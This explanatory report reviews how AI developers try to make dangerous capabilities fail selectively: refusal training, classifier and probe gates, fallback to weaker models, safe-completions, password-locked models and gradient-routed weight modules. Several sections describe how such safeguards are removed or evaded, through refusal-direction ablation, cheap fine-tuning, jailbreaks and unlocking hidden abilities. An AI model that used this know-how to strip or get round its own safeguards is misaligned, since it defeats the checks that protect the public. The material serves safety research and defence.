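# Can AI capabilities be made to fail only for harmful uses?

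## What it means for a capability to fail selectively

Selective degradation means making an AI system perform worse on some uses while it keeps its performance on others. It attracts interest because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn skills in many subjects from an enormous body of text, including some skills that their developers would rather not make available to everyone. Virology is the usual example, because what a vaccine researcher needs to know about viruses overlaps heavily with what someone planning an attack would need. Defenders and attackers also need much of the same knowledge to find flaws in software. Researchers call such knowledge dual use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because the companies'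 tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

One response is to remove the capability entirely, either by never training it into the model or by erasing it afterwards, but then no user has it, including the vaccine researcher. Selective degradation is meant to make the capability fail for harmful uses while preserving it for legitimate work like hers.

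### Ability, willingness and access

"Can the model do this?" can mean three things. It may be a question about capability, which Bengio and colleagues define as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. It may be about willingness, the tendency that training has given the model to use its abilities for some requests and not others. A refusal is evidence about willingness and does not change the ability. Or the question may be about what a particular user can get out of the system, which also depends on everything the developer has put around the model. For instance, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged cybersecurity question in the Fable 5 app goes to an older model, while vetted partners can put it to Mythos 5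 directly.

Whether a model agrees to answer dangerous questions doesn't show whether it can answer them. It may refuse every question it could answer correctly, or agree to help but give useless answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing open models, therefore measures dangerous capability and compliance with dangerous requests separately.

In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between suppressing a capability and removing it. Training a model to refuse mostly suppresses the capability, also known as masking, because the model stops giving the answer but the knowledge behind it stays in the weights. They want "capability control" to meet a stricter standard, a hard limit that holds in every context and that no user can get around. Selective degradation has a different goal, which is more awkward in one respect. The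 capability has to keep working for the right request or the right person, so there is always something left for the wrong person to find.

### Weights, fine-tuning and the equipment around a model

Training adjusts a model's billions of weights a little at a time until its outputs improve. Nobody writes the knowledge in by hand, and there is no entry marked "virology" to delete. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

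Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. A law firm might use it to teach a model its house style. Developers use it to teach models to refuse, and other people can use the same procedure to teach those models to stop refusing.

Other safeguards sit outside the weights. A safety classifier is a separate automated system that screens requests or outputs and can block them. A probe is a small detector that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before answering, instead of its text. Probes can also test for masking. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, trained probes to pick out correct answers from the activations of a model that no longer gave them, to check whether the knowledge was gone or only masked. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a safeguard, and a universal jailbreak works on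 a whole class of harmful tasks instead of a single question.

### What a gate can depend on

A gate is any mechanism that controls whether a capability is available for a given request, user or configuration. The gates in existing proposals use four kinds of information.

- The content of the request. A classifier or probe judges the prompt, or the answer as it comes out, and the system then answers, refuses, or hands the question to a less capable model (a fallback). The capability itself stays as it was.
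- The configuration of the weights. The developer arranges training so that a capability depends on an identifiable part of the weights, and then runs the model with that part switched on or off.
- An attempt to retrain the weights. The model behaves normally until someone fine-tunes it for harm, and then the retraining makes little headway or spoils the model. Weights that stay safe under this treatment have tamper resistance. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts the goal in terms of cost: stripping out the safeguard should take effort closer to a full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.
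- The identity of the user. Under trusted access, vetted people get what the public does not. Li and colleagues suggested serving ordinary users a model without the hazardous knowledge and giving approved virologists and security professionals the unrestricted one. The developer then has to verify who its customers are and what they intend.

Siddiqui and colleagues sort the field differently, by whether the developer intervenes in the training data, the weights or the deployed system, which is a sensible way to plan defences. Sorting by what the gate responds to has the advantage of showing what an attacker must do: make a request look innocent, restore a missing component, outlast resistant weights or pass as somebody else.

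### How much the attacker can touch

Most users can only send text to a model and receive text back. The developer can inspect all of it, close accounts and fix a vulnerability once someone finds it. An attacker with only this access has to rely on jailbreaks or on lying about who they are.

Some companies also sell hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on its own machines, and the customer queries the result. The customer can thus change the weights without seeing them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten adversarially designed examples compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. That is an old model, and a provider can screen the uploaded data and the tuned model's answers. Still, an outsider with this access can try to weaken the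 model's refusals through training, as well as look for prompts that get around them.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a closed model's weights can be stolen. (Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities.) Add-on filters don't help in either case, because the person running the model can switch them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. It adds that removing safety training is far cheaper when weights are public, which seems at odds with the twenty-cent figure above. I think its stronger point is that publication is irreversible, because nobody can recall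 a downloaded file.

Request gates and identity gates therefore stop working once the weights are public. A configuration gate survives only if the developer leaves the dangerous part out of the published file, which has the same effect as removing the capability for everyone who downloads it. Tamper resistance is the only kind of gate designed specifically for this situation.

### A precedent: the mining limiter

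Nvidia made an earlier attempt at selective failure in computer hardware. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were competing with gamers for graphics cards, it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter on mining. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the driver, the software that operates the card, looked for specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by around 50 percent. The limiter was intact for less than three weeks. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that in March Nvidia itself released a developer driver without the complete limiter. The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's signature, and it had no expiry date and had spread too widely to recall. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*,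 Nvidia then updated the limiter so that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would not run the faulty driver, and extended it to newly made cards of three other models. The mining-software company NiceHash gradually bypassed that version, reaching 70 percent of full speed in August 2021 and 100 percent on all but two of the limited cards in May 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Nvidia dropped the limiter that October, after Ethereum had stopped using mining. The limiter therefore slowed mining to some extent for about a year, even though miners physically owned the hardware. But Nvidia had an easier recognition problem, since a mining algorithm is fixed and public, while a harmful request to a chatbot can take any form.

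### What would count as success

A gate has to lower performance on harmful uses and preserve it on benign ones. Measuring only harmful uses is not enough, because a model that answers nothing would pass. The typical failure on benign uses is the false positive, a legitimate request that the gate blocks or downgrades, and an average score can hide which uses are affected most. Li and colleagues tested a form of unlearning, which is training that tries to erase chosen knowledge from a finished model. The overall score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, barely moved, but scores on its virology and computer-security sections dropped sharply, so most of the loss would fall on people who work in those fields.

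Both results must also hold when someone attacks the gate and after the model is fine-tuned. The *MAIAM* paper notes that even benign training data can weaken a model's refusals. The results must hold under composition too, where someone combines requests, models, users or restrictions and the whole behaves differently from its parts. For example, a person might divide a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. The relevant harm is uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the user could get from other available tools.

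### WMDP and the limits of multiple choice

Much of the evidence about harmful performance comes from one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores 25 percent. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors, neighbouring topics and components of the dangerous knowledge, because a public list of questions and answers about weapons would itself help an attacker. The writers also removed anything the experts considered sensitive.

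The "proxy" in the name therefore refers to two gaps. One is between the public questions and the more dangerous knowledge they stand for. Li and colleagues tested this gap with 122 biology questions they withheld as too sensitive. A small model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the withheld set as on the public one, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good stand-in for the withheld ones, though it comes from one model and one subject.

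The withheld questions are also multiple choice, so they cannot help with the wider gap, which is between knowing facts and being able to use them. A low score suggests that a model knows too little to be much use to an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it would be useful, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives the same warning about the chemistry questions. Developers have an obvious interest in that caveat, but Li and colleagues had already stated it when they introduced the test. A model can also sometimes choose the right option when it could not have produced the answer without seeing the options. For this reason, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering (leaving chosen material out of the training data), reports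 a fill-in-the-blank version alongside the multiple-choice one.

WMDP scores also provide very little information about request gates. The questions are bland enough that models almost never refuse them, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) uses the chemistry set to estimate the knowledge behind commercial models' safeguards. A classifier could block every real weapons request without changing the model's score. WMDP suits interventions that change the weights, but request gates are better measured by how often harmful requests succeed and how much work a jailbreak takes.

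High scores are now common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four open models that scored between 78 and 86 percent on the biology questions and between 65 and 77 percent on chemistry. Measuring how much such knowledge helps a person requires an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only, for example, the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory, and access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. In June 2026 Anthropic reported significant uplift from Mythos 5 in a much smaller chemical-weapons planning exercise, done on paper. It compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only internet access.

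## Judging each request: refusals, classifiers and weaker substitutes

A gate that checks each request and leaves the model's knowledge intact has practical advantages for developers. Most people never ask about the dangerous subjects, so they lose nothing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that more than 95 percent of sessions ran without any intervention, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as the less restricted Mythos 5. Developers can also adjust the gate fairly easily, without changing the model, if a new kind of misuse appears or the gate catches too many harmless questions. A developer that had left virology out of the training data would have to retrain the model to add it.

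### Refusal training

The earliest method was to train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, because the same model judges the request and writes the answer. But the training only hides the dangerous capability, which remains in the model.

A model's refusals can be easy to remove. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each one they found a single direction in the activations, meaning a pattern of change in the model's internal numbers, that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and barely changed their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B, a small Google model, declined to list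 the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Users of a hosted model can't edit its activations, so they can't attack it this way. However, Arditi and colleagues also found that one well-known type of jailbreak prompt weakens the same internal signal, so users can interfere with it through text alone.

Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, although steering a model along any of them has similar effects. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that separated a model's internal signal for "this is harmful" from its signal for "refuse". Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal disappeared but the harm signal remained, so a detector that reads the harm signal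 might still work after refusal has failed.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse questions about making biological and chemical weapons, but models with such training were still vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company gave this vulnerability as its reason for adding separate detectors.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written list of rules called a constitution. The version for chemical weapons has a permitted list, which includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and a forbidden list, which includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. Without the permitted list, the system blocks too many harmless questions.

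A language model with no refusal training then writes examples of both permitted and prohibited requests and answers. Anthropic creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also uses another model to generate new attacks and adds harmless material from contractors. Anthropic can regenerate this large synthetic training set whenever it changes the rules.

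Anthropic used this data to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier scores the prompt, and the output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word), each time estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the answer stops mid-sentence. Scoring the text as it appears lets the user start reading immediately instead of waiting for a check on the finished answer.

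To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent more than 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions, and nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a lighter version. It refused over 95 percent of a set of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 percent more computing power. These modest increases are sometimes quoted alongside the 3,000 hours of attacks, which tested the prototype rather than the lighter version.

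*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a rebuilt version of this design. The earlier version judged the prompt and the answer separately, so if the prompt set up a code, an answer in that code could look harmless. The new version replaces the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. In tests with human attackers, this change more than halved the rate of serious breaches, but the safeguards needed 50 percent more computing power.

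They brought the cost down by putting a cheaper screen in front. The screen only has to pick out exchanges that deserve a closer look, so it can afford many false alarms. A harmless exchange that it flags goes to the larger classifier, which usually clears it. Cunningham and colleagues first used a small language model as the screen and then replaced it with a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations. The probe computes

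p(harm) = σ(W·ψ + b)

where ψ stands for the activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe is nearly free. On Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, it would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

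Training the probe to work on unfinished text was harder. When two answers share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent estimate of harm on the opening, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues weighted the training towards the points where the probe was most confident of harm, which let it score the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger it.

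In the final system the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The verdict on those exchanges combines both scores:

z(final) = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got useful detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

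| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Attackers found one serious breach of the last design and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. The refusal figure comes from a trial that ran the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

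Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87 percent drop in refusals from the 0.38 percent rate in the 2025 paper. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The saving in computing is much more impressive. Anthropic estimates that screening adds roughly 1 percent to the computing Claude Opus 4 needs, which makes it practical to screen every conversation.

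### What happens to a flagged request in Fable 5

These classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, subjects that few users ask about. With Fable 5, Anthropic extended the approach to cybersecurity and to most of biology and chemistry. It also added classifiers for distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival) and for work on building frontier language models. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, any difference in what they can do for a user comes from these safeguards.

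For cybersecurity, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The two scores together determine whether an exchange is blocked. To train the classifier, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that most concerned it, and added attacks from its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because it considered these the main route to widespread abuse.

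A flag has different consequences in different products. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes automatically to the most recent Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and a notice tells the user which model answered. In the Messages API, the interface through which other companies build on Claude, the default is a block. The software gets back a refusal with a category attached, and its developer can retry with another model or opt in to automatic fallback. So the same question might get a weaker answer in the app and no answer at all in a customer's own product. (The classifier for frontier AI development originally worked differently, and Anthropic switched it to fallback within two days of launch.)

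The biology gate is much broader than earlier ones. Earlier Claude models blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and those blocks remain in place. Fable 5 also hands over most requests about biology and chemistry, whether or not they look harmful. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced attackers might benefit from help with risky research that the narrow blocks would miss, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

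Anthropic's example was the adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to deliver genetic material. Without specific training, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell better than specialised protein models did. Gene therapists need that skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and the request may look the same in both cases. Here Anthropic mostly judges the subject of the request rather than its purpose, and it concedes that the restriction is broader than it would like.

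### How much weaker the substitute is

Fallback protects people only if the substitute is worse at the dangerous task. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards and Opus 4.8 on several cybersecurity benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and awards up to 16 flags for each as the model progresses from a crash to running code of its choice. In the Firefox test, the model must turn known crashes into a working exploit, in a version of the browser's engine that lacks some of its usual protections. OSS-Fuzz tests whether a model can find flaws in open-source software without hints, and CyberGym tests whether it can reproduce a known flaw from a description.

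| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: share of flags captured | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox: trials with a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model caused a memory-safety crash or better | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it gained at least some control over writing to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |

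The drop in capability from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 depends on the task. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at reproducing a flaw that someone has described, but about ten times less likely to finish a Firefox exploit. In the Firefox test, it often got partway without completing the attack. This pattern suits a security gate because the largest loss comes at the most dangerous step. However, a developer who relies on fallback has to accept whatever strengths the substitute model has.

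The substitution also leaves legitimate users with a weaker model. A biologist whose question goes to Opus 4.8 still gets a capable assistant, but she would probably have preferred Mythos 5. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80 percent of the time.

Anthropic also ran Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, where each attempt could last up to 300 turns, or steps of the model's work. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The early steps of building an exploit, such as reading code and getting a program to run, resemble ordinary debugging, which probably explains the delay. 10a Labs, which tested the safeguards for Anthropic, similarly found that the classifiers detected the overall pattern of an attack once enough of its pieces had appeared.

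Until the safeguards flag a request, however, the user has the full model. If Opus 4.8 then continues the task, it might build on work that it could not have done as well itself. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyber evaluations when the safeguards blocked flagged requests outright, which suggests that the early turns were of little use by themselves. That result doesn't show how much those turns would help a second model that took over, and the evaluations did not include anyone trying to evade the safeguards.

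Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks beyond Opus 4.8. It inferred this from how consistently the classifiers fired, and the system card has no separate capability scores for Fable 5. The inference is plausible for tasks like these, where the safeguards missed only three attempts. A direct test of the handover would make it more convincing. So would reporting the spread of the delays as well as the average, since the stronger model can do more work before a late flag.

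### Refusing, substituting or answering in part

OpenAI developed another alternative to refusal, which keeps the same model but limits the detail in its answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) presents this method as a response to a weakness in training a model to judge the user's intent. The researchers used two differently worded prompts to ask o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. It answered fully when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious.

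Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving a high-level answer without operational detail, and refusing with an explanation and some safer alternatives. During reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, each response gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

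r = h × s

A detailed answer that seriously breaks the safety policy gets no reward, however useful it is, because its safety score s is 0. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward because its helpfulness score h is low. A general overview with useful suggestions can score well on both. Under OpenAI's revised policy, the test is whether a response would meaningfully lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves operate but should not coach someone through stealing a car. If the user explicitly states a harmful intention, the model should refuse to give even a general description.

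Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with it, gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3. Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion again improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, apart from a slight decline on malicious requests about illicit activity.

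Safe completion raised the helpfulness score on malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale, but some of that improvement comes from the scale itself, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. Ratings from human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy are better evidence. In the controlled comparison, they found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of cases and the refusal model more helpful in 30 percent, and they rated the two about equally safe.

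The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent for o3. A simple count of failures would not show this improvement, which matters for a gate that will sometimes fail. In similar work by other researchers, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but steers the wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

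An honest user who is wrongly flagged is usually better off with a partial answer or a weaker model than with a refusal. Anthropic made this argument for falling back to a weaker model, and it helps explain why the company was willing to cover whole subjects. Mistaken flags do less harm to users, so the developer can tolerate more of them. Partial answers are more precise than fallback, because they can withhold a dangerous procedure while still explaining the science around it.

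Fallback to a weaker model is safer than a partial answer when the user is an attacker. A model that gives a partial answer can still give the full one, and a cleverer prompt may extract it. After a fallback, even a successful jailbreak gets only what the weaker model can do. This seems to have happened in practice. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a commentary on the next version of Fable, reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack evaluations ran on the fallback model. But fallback protects only to the extent that the substitute is less capable. Opus 4.8 still produced a working Firefox exploit in 8.8 percent of trials, and because Anthropic's policy is to use the most recent Opus model, attackers will be able to get more from the substitute with each upgrade. Fallback also offers no protection if the gate fails to flag the request.

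### Later releases

Anthropic has kept the same basic design but changed which requests it allows. With Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, it began allowing every user to search source code for vulnerabilities. The change makes sense because defenders need to find flaws, and in the earlier results the models differed most in exploiting them. Anthropic also reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch and left the biology safeguards unchanged.

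It also offered indirect access through Claude Security, a product for business customers that scans their code and suggests patches for a person to review. The product runs on Mythos 5.1, so customers benefit from the stronger model's abilities for a defined purpose without getting open-ended access to the model.

The safeguards still interfere with unrelated work. paddo points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because the cyber safeguards were triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two models have identical weights, so the gap is an unusually clean measure of how much the safeguards lower performance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one underlying model with cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. The main change to access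 is that more organisations can apply for Mythos.

OpenAI has relied more on refusals. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, captured every flag on ExploitBench, so Mythos 5's 78 percent is no longer the top score. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity in progress. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses to create even proof-of-concept exploits, and OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a group of testers. Outside security work, OpenAI has continued to develop partial answers. It reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, while refusing fewer harmless ones.

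## Switching capabilities on and off inside the weights

A gate inside the weights would switch off a dangerous capability and keep the rest of the model at full strength. Request gates, by contrast, either leave that capability in the running model or hand the whole request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* uses virology as its example. A vetted biosecurity lab could use a version of the model with advanced virology knowledge, while everyone else used a version without it. An attacker who jailbroke the public version would gain much less, because it would lack that knowledge.

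A developer could get the same result by training two models on different text. But each additional combination of permitted subjects would need its own training run, which is far too expensive for the largest models. With a switch, one training run might be enough for all users.

### Password-locked models

An early version of the idea put the switch in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They did this to test whether evaluators would find abilities known to be hidden in a model, not to propose a safeguard.

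For programming, the researchers fine-tuned a capable DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights. They paired prompts containing the password with good solutions, and prompts without it with solutions from Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. The finished model wrote good code when given the password and imitated Pythia otherwise.

Fine-tuning easily undid the lock, even without the password. In tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked other subjects, including some that had a different password. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good demonstrations, they could often recover the ability by rewarding correct answers, as long as the locked model sometimes produced one.

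The lock was probably weak because fine-tuning had changed when the model used its ability but had done little to the ability itself. Locking a model earlier helped somewhat. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though they still needed fairly few examples. A sturdier lock would have to control where in the weights the knowledge is stored.

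### Routing knowledge into chosen weights

Ordinary training doesn't let developers control which weights learn which subject. After each batch of text, the training procedure computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions, and adjusts all the weights. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues proposed labeling the text by subject and blocking some of the gradients according to the label, so that text on a chosen subject changes only a chosen set of weights. Deleting those weights later should delete the model's knowledge of that subject. The blocking happens only during training, and the finished model runs normally.

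Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons that process it. What happened next depended on the text:

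- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the model got practice at working without them.
- The remaining articles changed all the weights as usual. Some of these contained biology that the labels had missed.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the resulting model with two models trained on filtered text, one without the biology articles and one that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general performance, the model with deleted weights was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. It also kept some of the knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the stricter filter had removed. The method made training on general text about 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

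Surprisingly, a model trained on biology articles could end up with less knowledge of biology than one trained without them, probably because the labels are imperfect. An article filed under geography may contain a lot of biology, which a filter leaves in and ordinary training spreads through the model. With gradient masking, the reserved weights specialise in biology early on, and after that even unlabelled biology text mostly changes those weights, an effect researchers call absorption.

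Shilov and colleagues measured absorption using children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one test they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

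The Wikipedia model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn biology to the level of a model trained on everything, the same number as for the stricter filter. A model treated with the unlearning method from Li and colleagues' WMDP paper needed 50.

### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. They did the work at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds extra neurons to every layer and groups them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the neurons in a layer is

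h(out) = E(core)(h(in)) + m₁E₁(h(in)) + m₂E₂(h(in)) + …

where h(in) is the information entering the layer, E(core) is the general-purpose block of neurons, E₁, E₂ and so on are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

In the main experiment on dual-use subjects, the type of text determined which weights changed. In this table, the core includes everything outside the modules.

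| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus one random module in a fifth of batches | All those in use |
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module every time, core in half of batches |

Training on general text with a random module switched on keeps general performance steady no matter which modules are on later. Anthropic describes the general-purpose weights as frozen whenever the model trains on virology. This is a simplification, because the table shows that some virology does reach those weights, though Roland and colleagues can adjust how much.

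To remove virology after training, the developer sets the virology module's m to 0 or deletes the module from the file. A value between 0 and 1 gives partial access. As Roland and colleagues raised m from 0 to 1, the model's performance on that subject rose smoothly while its general performance stayed flat.

#### How GRAM compares with filtering and unlearning

Roland and colleagues score each model by comparing it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the text. The score, which they call the compute ratio, is

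compute ratio = s(tested model) / s(ordinary model)

where s is the number of training steps that the ordinary model needs to predict a subject that well. A score of 1 means the tested model matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches the ordinary model halfway through training. A successful gate would give high scores on permitted subjects and low scores on removed ones.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 26 million weights on two million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. The model had a separate module for each of four topics, such as alien encounters. The researchers compared it with data filtering, which required a separate model for each configuration. They also compared it with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the chosen subject, and with LoRA adapters, small add-ons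 trained for each of the four topics on top of a model that had seen only the other stories.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The score was still 0.77 after the removal, presumably because a model can learn most of what helps to predict a story about aliens from other children's stories. The filtered models scored about the same on topics they had never seen. Turning the module off did change the content of the stories. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the model continued with a small alien when the module was on and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

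In a second, more realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on general text, permitted subjects and removed subjects. It used a fifth of the computing, because filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five configurations.

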